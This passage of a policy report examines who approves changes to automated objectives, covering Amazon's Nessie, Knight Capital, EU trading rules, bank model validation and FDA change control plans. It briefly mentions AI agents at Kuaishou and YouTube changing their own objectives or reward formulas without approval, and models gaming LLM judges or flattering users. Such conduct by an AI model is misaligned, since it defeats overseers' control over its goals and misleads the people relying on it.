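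No court has decided whether this account is true. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in its *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), repeated the allegations as background when it let investors sue as a group. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, as Wolfe (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*. Three weeks later, Zillow agreed to a $212.5 million settlement that still needs court approval, according to Bishop (2026) in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*. Because the case is about what Zillow told shareholders, it does not address who inside the company had the right to raise the bids.

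### Amazon's Project Nessie

Amazon's retail arm often matches its competitors' prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law, alleges that Amazon also built software to lead those competitors upward. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2023) describes a tool called Project Nessie, which Amazon started using in 2014. For each product, the tool

1. predicted how likely the cheapest competing store was to follow a price increase by Amazon;
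2. raised Amazon's price where that was most likely;
3. kept the higher price once the competitor had followed.

Competitors often took time to respond, and Amazon was more expensive in the meantime. According to the FTC, Amazon accepted this if other stores followed at least 20% of the time.

Invented figures show why such a low rate can be enough. Say Amazon buys an item for 8 and sells 100 units at 10, for a profit of 200. At 11 it sells 95 if the competitor follows, for a profit of 285, and 60 if not, for 180. The increase pays on average if the chance of being followed is above

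(200 − 180) ÷ (285 − 180) = 19%

A manager who approves the 20% threshold is deciding how often customers may find a lower price elsewhere, in return for higher profits when they can't.

The FTC alleges that Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, and changed how widely it ran:

- Amazon paused it for the holiday season and its Prime Day sale because of "increased media focus and customer traffic".
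- In January 2017 Amazon ran it on twice as many products as before the holidays, to recover the profit it had missed.
- Later that year Amazon widened its use to help close a projected $450 million gap in operating profit.
- In 2019 Amazon paused it, which the FTC attributes to regulators' scrutiny.
- In January 2022 Doug Herrington, who ran Amazon's stores worldwide, asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic".

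According to the FTC, Amazon calculated that the extra profit was over $1 billion for 2016 through 2018. In 2015, revenue fell while profit rose by $363 million. Similarly, when w drops from 20 to 0 in the pricing example, revenue falls from 2,500 to 2,400 while profit rises by 100.

Amazon rejects this description. Its spokesman Tim Doyle told Search Engine Land, for *Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*, that Nessie was meant to keep price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said it ran on some products for a few years, didn't work as intended, and was scrapped. The FTC says Amazon used it on products it was already selling at a profit. Both claims can be true of different products, and records of the margins before each price increase should show which was typical. A federal judge allowed the FTC's case to go ahead in 2024 and later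 set the trial for February 2027.

If the FTC is right about how Nessie was switched on and off, a single approval of the tool in 2014 would have covered very little, because someone could double the number of products or turn it off until reporters lost interest without changing the formula. The FTC says Herrington asked about a restart, but it doesn't name whoever ordered the earlier ones. If each switch had been logged with the reason and a name, some of these reasons would have been awkward to record.

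### When the experiment is the price change

In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the policy group Groundwork Collaborative published the results of a test in which 437 volunteers looked up the same items from the same stores at the same time on Instacart, a grocery delivery app. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said that retailers were running randomized price tests through its software and that the tests did not use shoppers' personal data. On December 22, less than two weeks after the report, Instacart stopped letting retailers run these tests.

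As with live tests of a feed, approval at full rollout comes too late for the people in the test. A shop might charge half its customers 50 and the other half 60 to learn which price is better. By the time anyone approves the full rollout, the second group has already paid a fifth more. This happens even without bad intentions, because a test of two prices has to show some people the higher one.

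Responsibility is also harder to assign for a pricing system than for a feed. The retailer sets the prices, the platform supplies the testing software and shows the result, and shoppers may blame either. In this case the platform had the final say but used it only after the tests became public.

### What pricing laws require

The newest laws mostly require companies to disclose personalized prices or forbid them to coordinate prices with competitors. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, generally requires a seller to display a notice when it uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. A truly random price test seems to fall outside the law, since it uses no personal data to decide who pays more.

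California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more businesses share and that use competitors' data. It bans using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring another business to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. The law would probably not cover Nessie, which the FTC describes as Amazon's own tool, operating without any agreement. New York has also restricted software that coordinates rents among landlords.

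Since 2022, online sellers in the European Union have had to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalized a price, but they don't have to explain the formula. Sellers that advertise a discount must generally compare the reduced price with the lowest price from at least the previous 30 days. The EU's AI Act classes the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, but not ordinary retail pricing.

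None of these consumer-pricing rules requires a named person or a regulator to approve a change in a pricing objective before it takes effect. A shop could cut w from 20 to 0 without approval and still comply with all of them. The duty to disclose might affect the decision, since someone has to know that a price is personalized to label it, but the duty applies to what the customer sees. Securities-trading rules regulate more of how a firm controls its own software.

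### Where prices differ from feeds

A shop can usually measure its profit in dollars within days, so a pricing team has less need than a feed team to guess what its metric is worth. Zillow had less of this advantage because it could count the homes it bought each day but learned what they were worth only when it tried to resell them months later. For most of the summer, the purchase count made its higher bids look successful.

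Competitors can also see a new price and respond to it, sometimes automatically. Like creators on a feed, they may not react to a small test. If the shop then cuts its price for everyone and competitors match it, the cut will bring fewer extra sales than the test predicted. A price increase can turn out better than its test if competitors raise their prices too, and the FTC says Amazon built Nessie to find where they would.

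Profit is easier to measure than customers' losses, which can distort an approval. Cutting w from 20 to 0 raises the shop's profit by 100. The 40 customers who still buy pay 10 more each, or 400 in total. Another 10, who valued the item at more than 50, stop buying and lose about 50 between them, so customers are 450 worse off. The test results will show the gain in profit, but they won't show the customers' loss unless someone decides to estimate it.

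## Whom do trading and banking rules make responsible for a change?

Consumer-pricing law lets a shop change what its pricing software aims for without anyone's approval. But in the EU and the UK, senior managers of investment firms that trade by algorithm must designate a person to authorize each substantial update. US trading rules require a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls once a year. Bank regulators rely mainly on experts who challenge a model independently of its developers. None of these trading and banking rules was written for feeds or shops, but they cover in detail who is responsible for a change to an automated system.

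### Knight Capital's missing second check

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, faulty software cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years:

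1. Knight's router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to stop once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
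3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused the flag, or on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg.
4. From July 27 staff installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.
5. On August 1 seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were full.

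The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

Anyone who had checked the flag would have found it set correctly on all the servers, but it had a different meaning on the eighth. A reviewer checking an objective weight can likewise miss a problem when the configured value is right but other code changes its effect.

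Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their screen didn't show the limit, and exceeding it didn't block further orders. Staff then rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked, which made Power Peg run on those servers too.

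The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, but the conclusion is convincing, since a second technician would only have had to compare eight servers. The technician would have needed no authority over Knight's strategy. An executive who signed off on the new code would not have caught the installation mistake, because the code worked.

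Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), under 3% of what it had already lost. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software. The case was the first under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. That rule requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset capital limits, and requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply.

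Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate in March 2012. By mistake, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements to support his. In the reviews behind these statements, Knight had never considered whether the router might malfunction. It had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Knight had also lost almost $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

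### The named approver in EU and UK trading rules

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 assigns responsibility for individual changes, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. The current UK text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) in the Handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, still has the January 2021 wording of the articles on authorization, limits and material changes. An October 2025 update to the article on yearly validation mostly replaced references to EU law. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, was still relying on the same articles in February 2026.

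| Duty | Who performs it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize a new algorithm or a "substantial update" (Article 5) | Someone whom senior management has designated | At deployment or update |
| Review a material change to the live trading environment (Article 11) | Someone whom senior management has designated | Before the change, in proportion to its size |
| Set limits on prices, orders, positions, and the number of instruments and venues (Article 8) | The firm | Before deployment |
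| Monitor trading (Article 16) | The trader in charge and an independent risk function | Whenever the firm is sending orders |
| Restart a system after it reaches its limit on repeated executions (Article 15) | A designated staff member | After the automatic stop |
| Validate the algorithms and the approval process (Article 9) | Risk staff write the report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it | Every year |

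Article 11 also requires firms to tell the traders in charge, the compliance staff and the risk staff about any change to how a system functions. A change can therefore be too small to need a review but still require notice. For each material change to trading software, the firm must record when it happened, who made it, who approved it and what it was, but it doesn't have to record why. Such a record would have shown who restarted Amazon's Project Nessie, but not necessarily the reason.

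Articles 5 and 11 don't expressly require the approver to be someone other than the person who wrote the change, or to work outside the trading desk. The regulation's opening chapter, *General organisational requirements*, requires firms to separate trading desks from risk and compliance staff, so that nobody can conceal unauthorized trading, and to give those staff enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms. But on these provisions alone, a head of trading could apparently be the designated approver for the desk's own software.

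The rules are stricter about who monitors trading. The risk staff who watch an algorithm in real time must not report to its trader. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, adds that the head of a trading desk isn't independent of the desk's traders and that an IT department is too weak to challenge a trader. By that standard, the engineers who maintain a company's ranking code would be poor independent monitors of its product team, even if they understand the code well.

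ESMA also says that any change to a *hard block*, a limit that stops an order, should involve both risk and compliance staff. A trader may not get around a hard block by changing the limit or splitting the order, but may override a *soft block*, which only gives a warning. ESMA also expects firms to prevent loops by checking the running total of child orders against the parent order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

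Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. This *kill functionality* can't undo completed trades, so at Knight it would have helped only if staff had also stopped the router from sending new orders. The automatic stop in Article 15 could have acted sooner, because the firm sets in advance how many repeated executions trigger it. At 1,500 trades a second, a person who took one minute to decide would have let through another 90,000 trades.

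The regulation doesn't define "substantial update" or "material change" numerically, so each firm has to decide what counts as one. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten trading firms did this. Most had a clear and consistent definition of a material change, but some had not properly written theirs down. Some firms avoided the problem by having a senior manager approve every change. Others reviewed the changes that staff had classed as minor for any that were in fact material.

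Many firms kept a detailed list of their algorithms that recorded each one's objective, its owner and who was allowed to operate it. Many also reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in a new market. Facebook, by comparison, applied the same emoji weights in countries where "haha" meant different things.

The FCA also found that some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them, and that some limits had no clear owner. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms. The review is good evidence that firms can operate a named-approver system, but it didn't measure whether firms with stricter approval had fewer incidents.

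### Independent validation in banks

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. Until April 2026, US regulators' main guidance on these models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators then replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they may act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

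The guidance recommends *effective challenge* rather than assigning approval to a particular officer. Effective challenge means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to be objective, and the standing in the organization to get something changed. At Facebook, researchers had the expertise to identify the harm from reshares but lacked the standing to change the formula. A bank can meet this standard without a separate validation department, because the regulators care more about how rigorous the review is than about which department the reviewers work in.

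*Validation* tests whether a model works as expected, usually before its first use. Reviewers examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it afterwards. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, preferably with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

Comparing outputs with events works well for checking predictions. If a model forecasts that 2% of loans will default and 3% do, the reviewer has found an error. An objective weight can't be checked this way. Suppose a bank scores loan offers by expected profit plus 5 times the predicted chance that the customer stays. The reviewer can test the two predictions and estimate how much profit the bank gives up to keep more customers, but can't tell from loan records whether the 5 should have been a 4. Someone with authority over the bank's aims has to choose the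 weight, and the reviewer can only make sure that they know the consequences.

The guidance might not cover the weight, because it excludes "simple arithmetic calculations" and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It would clearly cover the models that predict profit and customer loyalty, but a formula that multiplies their outputs by fixed numbers and adds the results looks a lot like simple arithmetic. A cautious bank would still review the whole system together.

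In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and they cover all models that inform those banks' business decisions. Each bank must make one or more suitable senior managers responsible for its overall system of model controls. Independent validation is one of the statement's five principles. A senior manager is therefore responsible for how the bank reviews changes, but doesn't have to approve each one.

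The PRA's draft also had a separate clause for models that recalibrate themselves, but its *PS6/23* explains that the final version combined this with the clause on model changes. Slides from a 2025 meeting with banks, the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), explain that banks should therefore repeat development testing after a material change, and also when the changes in a dynamic model become material in total. The PRA suggests keeping track of immaterial changes so that the model doesn't drift without oversight.

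The slides warn that checking such a model every six months may not be often enough. A model that recalibrates daily would go through about 180 versions between checks. The PRA found that banks usually used a model's risk tier to decide how often to check it, but set few numerical limits. Some banks had put AI models in a lower tier than their own policies allowed. Whoever assigns the tier therefore has considerable influence over how closely anyone checks later changes.

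The PRA suggests that banks set measurable triggers for revalidating a model and approve a fallback beforehand, in case the live model deteriorates too fast to repair. Knight's failed rollback shows why staff should keep testing a fallback after approving it.

Independent review takes time. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that cautious risk departments may delay the use of AI, though participants disagreed about whether this much caution was right. One possible cause was a shortage of people with AI skills. A company that wants independent reviewers for its ranking weights could face the same shortage, since the people who understand the system best usually work on it.

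### Is each automatic step an update?

Suppose a broker's algorithm has to sell a large block of shares. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the client exposed to other price movements. The algorithm chooses the selling time T that minimizes

total cost = a/T + w × b × T

where a/T is the expected loss from pushing the price down, b × T is the risk from waiting, and w is the objective weight on that risk. The best selling time is √(a/(w × b)), so doubling w makes the sale 29% shorter.

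Suppose a tuner raises w by 2% every trading day. The first step shortens a four-hour sale by about two minutes. After 35 days w has doubled, and the sale takes about 2 hours 50 minutes. No single step looks important, but the algorithm by then trades very differently from the version someone approved.

Article 5 leaves open which of these steps, if any, is a substantial update. In its briefing, ESMA treats a change as material if it could affect an algorithm's behavior, risk or compliance with the rules. Even a 2% step affects behavior, so on a literal reading the firm would have to approve all 35 steps. But ESMA also warns that small recalibrations could add up to a material change, which makes sense only if a single recalibration can be immaterial. It says firms should consider new tests after retraining machine-learning components, but doesn't distinguish between retraining by staff and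 automatic nightly retraining.

The required records support the second reading. For a material change, the firm has to identify who made it and who approved it. An automatic step has neither person, unless the firm treats whoever approved the tuner as having approved all its steps. The most workable interpretation treats the tuner as part of the approved algorithm. Steps within the range the firm has tested then need no new approval, but a new tuning goal, a new tuning method or a wider range would need approval if the change is material. This is an inference from the texts, and no regulator has stated it as a rule.

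On this interpretation, the firm should test the algorithm across the whole range of weights the tuner can set, not only at the starting weight. Article 5 requires methods that ensure an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. If the tuner can move w anywhere between 1 and 4, the tests should include both ends of that range.

Firms need a separate trigger for accumulated drift, and neither ESMA nor the PRA's slides gives a threshold. Suppose the firm treats a 10% change in w as material. If it compares each day's weight with the previous day's, the trigger never fires, a problem that LinkedIn's 1% rule could also have. If it compares the weight with the last tested version, the trigger fires on the fifth day. The firm could also add up all movements regardless of direction, but a weight that rose by 6% and then fell back would set off the trigger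 even though the algorithm was back where it started.

ESMA is concerned with a material change in the model's *output*, which suggests comparing what the current and last tested versions would do with the same orders. This is better than measuring only the change in the weight, because equal changes in a weight can have very different effects.

Article 8's limits would probably not stop the drift. They restrict orders and positions, and a sale that takes 2 hours 50 minutes can stay within all of them. They suit the danger trading regulators worry about most, a flood of erroneous orders that disrupts the market. They don't show whether the algorithm strikes the right balance between price and risk for the client. A feed operator that copied these limits might cap how often the same author appears and still let the weight on replies drift.

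Order limits may also change automatically. ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to update these limits during the trading day as market conditions change. It also wants risk and compliance staff involved in any change to a hard block. A firm could meet both expectations by having those staff approve the formula that changes the limit, but ESMA doesn't say this explicitly.

| Change to a self-tuning system | EU and UK trading rules | UK bank expectations | US bank guidance |
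|---|---|---|---|
| One small automatic step | Left open; probably no new approval | Track it | No specific provision |
| Small steps that add up | ESMA tells firms to manage this risk | Retest once the total is material | Monitor, and reconsider the model if performance deviates |
| A new goal or method for the tuner | Authorization and prior review, if substantial or material | Retest if material | Validation suited to the scope of the change |
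| An edit by an LLM agent | No exemption; the firm remains responsible | No exemption for AI | Outside the guidance |

The US guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. The regulators plan to ask the public for information on such systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). If a bank let an LLM agent retune a conventional credit model, the guidance would cover the model but not the agent. A trading firm in the EU or the UK would have to record a person as the maker of each material change, even if an agent had written it. The regulation doesn't specify whether this person should be the engineer who started the agent, the manager who gave it access or the trader who uses the result.

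## Can a regulator approve future changes in advance?

Trading rules leave it unclear whether each small step of a self-tuning algorithm needs its own approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids this problem for medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make to a device and explains how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without further approval.

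Normally a manufacturer needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every month might have to apply 12 times a year. In December 2022, Congress created the exception for planned changes, and two years later the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices. The guidance isn't binding, and FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, stressed that plans are optional.

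### The three parts of a plan

In the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 version has the same three parts and explains each at length.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA prefers a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should also state how often it will update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version.

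The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. Its developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, so it can't rerun a test until the change passes by luck.

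The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Suppose a device's accuracy may fall by at most 3 percentage points, and two changes could each lower it by 2. Either change would be acceptable alone, but together they could lower accuracy by 4 points. OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it combined several adjustments to ChatGPT that had each looked good separately.

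### An allowed and a disallowed change

The FDA gives three types of change that may suit a plan:

- better performance after retraining on new data of the same kind;
- new inputs or compatible equipment, such as images from another make of scanner;
- some changes in use, for example for a group of patients within the approved population on whom the manufacturer previously had too little data.

Every change should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the device must keep its intended use.

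One of the guidance's hypothetical devices is a patient monitor for intensive care. It reads signals such as blood pressure and heart activity, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, but the retrained model could also miss more real emergencies. The plan therefore allows the change only if false alarms fall significantly and *sensitivity*, the share of real episodes that the monitor detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

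The FDA does not specify the numbers. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer must then show that the new version detects at least 87%, with the whole 95% confidence interval at or above that level. If the retrained model detects 89% of 400 test episodes, the interval runs from about 86% to 92%, so the change fails. If it detects 89% of 1,600 episodes, the interval runs from 87.5% to 90.5%, so the change passes. The plan therefore needs to fix the size of the test as well as the margin, or the manufacturer could influence the result by choosing how much data to collect.

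If the change passes, the manufacturer updates the label, informs users, files the results in its own records and releases the new version without another FDA review.

In the disallowed case, retraining leaves false alarms and sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. The FDA's caution makes sense, since a nurse may treat a patient who is still stable differently from one who is already unstable.

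Other examples in the guidance show how narrow a plan's permission is:

| Device | Change | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Run it on two more smartphones | No | The cameras meet the plan's minimum, and the tests passed |
| Skin lesion software | Use images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes | The plan doesn't include this technology |
| Skin lesion software | Let patients use it themselves | Yes | This brings risks that the plan doesn't address |
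| Ventilator software | Retrain it for one group of patients, but test it against a different reference standard | Yes | The manufacturer didn't follow the protocol |
| Feeding tube software | Detect collapsed lungs on the same X-rays | Yes | The plan doesn't include this function |

A *reference standard* is the accepted way to establish the right answer, such as a panel of clinicians. In the ventilator example, the FDA had already authorized the change, but the manufacturer lost its exemption because it couldn't carry out the test it had promised.

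### The original device as the reference point

The manufacturer measures the patient monitor's margin against the original device, so small losses can't add up from one version to the next, as they might under LinkedIn's 1% limit. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, followed much of this method when they updated it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how they retrained the software under an authorized plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The makers also checked that results for subgroups of patients were no worse than in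 the previous version. If they kept using that comparison through many updates, results for a small group could get slightly worse each time while the software still met its overall targets.

Even with a fixed reference point, the manufacturer has to propose a margin, and the FDA decides once whether to accept it. If hospitals using the monitor see 10,000 episodes of instability a year, a 3-percentage-point margin allows up to 300 more missed episodes a year in return for fewer false alarms. An objective weight sets the same kind of trade-off.

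### Automatic updates

The manufacturer has to state whether people or software will put each change into effect. The FDA accepts plans for devices that update themselves, including those that learn continuously, but says they are more complex to assess. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go, but doesn't prescribe the limits. It also encourages manufacturers to discuss such plans with its staff before applying.

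Frequent updates also mean more tests, so more bad updates will pass by luck, just as useless changes pass when AI agents run 100 experiments a week. If the same test data is reused, developers also gradually learn what does well on it. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

Statisticians are working on the first problem. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a way to control the errors of an AI analyst that judges one study after another while its decision procedure keeps changing. The analyst can approve or decline an action, such as launching a product feature, or pass the case to a human expert.

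Manufacturers may also use a language model to judge which updates are better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges. A model trained on a judge's ratings can learn to score well without giving better medical answers, much as a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings can learn to flatter users. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update a judge has selected. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether its proposals are feasible or useful.

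### What users learn, and what happens outside the plan

The FDA recommends that manufacturers state on a device's label that the device has an authorized plan for changes and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the label should describe what changed, how well the device now works, and what data the manufacturer used. It shouldn't describe changes that haven't happened yet. A public summary should give the planned changes, the tests, and the performance requirements, though the manufacturer can leave out trade secrets.

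If a change falls outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply. These usually require a new submission, because a plan contains only changes that would otherwise have needed one. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway risks seizure of the device or a court order.

A manufacturer generally also needs new authorization to change the plan, so it can't widen its own limits. Many of the AI agents that companies use to tune feeds work under looser rules. At Kuaishou, for example, software rewrites the agents' instructions.

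The company still has to review, approve and document each change internally. Unlike EU and UK trading rules, the guidance doesn't call for a designated approver. It relies on the manufacturer's quality system, the procedures the company uses to control design and production.

### How common are plans?

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a plan for future changes, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Of those 28, fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans only that December, so the share may have risen since.

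This count doesn't show how specific the plans are or whether manufacturers have used them. A plan to "improve accuracy" and a plan to raise sensitivity from 90% to 93% on one type of scan would each count once. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes should limit vague plans, and the public summaries would let a researcher check whether it does.

### The EU's version

In the US, each sector's regulator decides how to treat AI that keeps changing. The EU has a rule in its general AI law, the AI Act, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, the Act requires a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment.

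Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment.

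Take software that ranks job applicants by

predicted performance + w × predicted length of stay

and adjusts w as it learns from new hires. If the provider documented at the start that w could move between 0 and 1, a move from 0.4 to 0.6 would not need a new assessment. If the provider later added a term for the salary each applicant is likely to accept, the documents would not cover it. The provider would need a new assessment if the term affected compliance or changed the system's purpose.

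The main difference from the US method is that providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring. A provider could therefore approve its own list of future changes, and an authority might see the list only if it later inspected the documents. An independent body usually has to certify medical AI, which is closer to the FDA's method.

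A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because the law lists its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. Ordinary shop pricing and most feeds are not on the list. A feed operator's software could still be partly covered, because the law's hiring category includes targeted job advertisements.

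None of these duties applies yet, so there is no record of how broadly providers will describe their future changes or whether authorities will object. The EU amended the law in July 2026 to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU delayed them partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The first of these standards came out only in October 2026. The amendment also moved AI in machinery out of the full high-risk regime and into the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

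### Would the method work for a feed?

Clinicians can usually agree on whether a patient became unstable, but nobody can look up whether a reply should count ten times as much as a like, as it did in the code X released in August 2026. A feed operator could copy the form of an FDA plan by setting a range for the reply weight and a limit on how often users hide posts. If a change passed, the operator would know that hides had stayed within the limit, but not that the new weight was right.

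Devices have less of an advantage here than they seem to, because accuracy is only a proxy for patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues put their main finding in the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices cleared through 2023. Only 368 had reported details of a study, and six of those studies were randomized trials. A monitor that detects more emergencies probably helps patients, just as a feed with more likes may please its users, but someone has to check whether either benefit occurs.

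The more important difference is that the FDA has the authority to decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable in exchange for a quieter ward. Doctors may disagree about the number, but once the FDA accepts a margin, the manufacturer has to keep to it. No outside body had that authority over Facebook's weight on angry reactions.

A feed also lacks a fixed intended use, but a company could write one by naming its north-star metric in the plan and treating any change of that metric as outside the plan. Facebook's adoption of "meaningful social interactions" would then have needed new approval, even if the first edits to the weights had been small.

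Writing the measure down also carries a risk, because the plan keeps protecting whatever its first approver chose. For a patient monitor, that is the detection of emergencies, which hardly anyone would want to give up. But if Facebook had made meaningful social interactions the measure that must not fall, its plan would have automatically blocked any correction to reshares that lowered that measure, much as Zuckerberg's condition did in 2020. A plan for a feed therefore needs a way for people to challenge the protected measure, and probably an expiry date.

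Testing on locked data also works less well for feeds. A chest X-ray stays the same whichever model analyzes it, but users and creators change their behavior when the ranking changes. The operator would need to run live tests, within limits set by the plan, and check again some months after launch.

Other parts of the method don't depend on agreement about the goal. A company can list the permitted changes, set pass marks before testing, compare each version with the one it originally approved, and test changes in combination. A specific list would have caught the switch that Kuaishou's agents made from a relevance score to one based on viewing duration, unless the list permitted it. It would also have caught the new factor that YouTube's agents added to their reward formula. In both cases a person would have had to decide whether the new objective was acceptable, since testing could not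 have settled that.

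## Should regulators, the public or users have a say in the weights?

A company that writes its own plan for future changes also chooses which goals the plan protects. Outsiders can take over part of that choice. EU and Chinese laws require platforms to disclose information about how they rank posts, and a UK rule will soon give websites advance notice of changes to Google's search rankings. In the US, a public process sets the weights that determine who is offered a donated lung first. Several social media apps now let users adjust their own feeds.

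### What platforms must report in the EU and China

A regulator can demand documents from a company and punish it for lying, which users can't do. It can also act for people who don't use the service but are harmed by a weight, such as voters whose politicians turn negative to do well on Facebook.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators some say in the weights. Article 27 requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must name the most significant criteria and give "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". But Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that platforms don't have to disclose every parameter. The duty also doesn't apply to search engines.

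Suppose a platform explains that replies count more than likes because they take more effort. If it then raises the reply weight from 5 to 10 while keeping the like weight at 0.5, a predicted reply counts 20 times as much as a like instead of 10 times, but the explanation is still accurate and the platform can leave it unchanged. Verfassungsblog (2023) warned that the value of Article 27 would depend on how people interpreted it.

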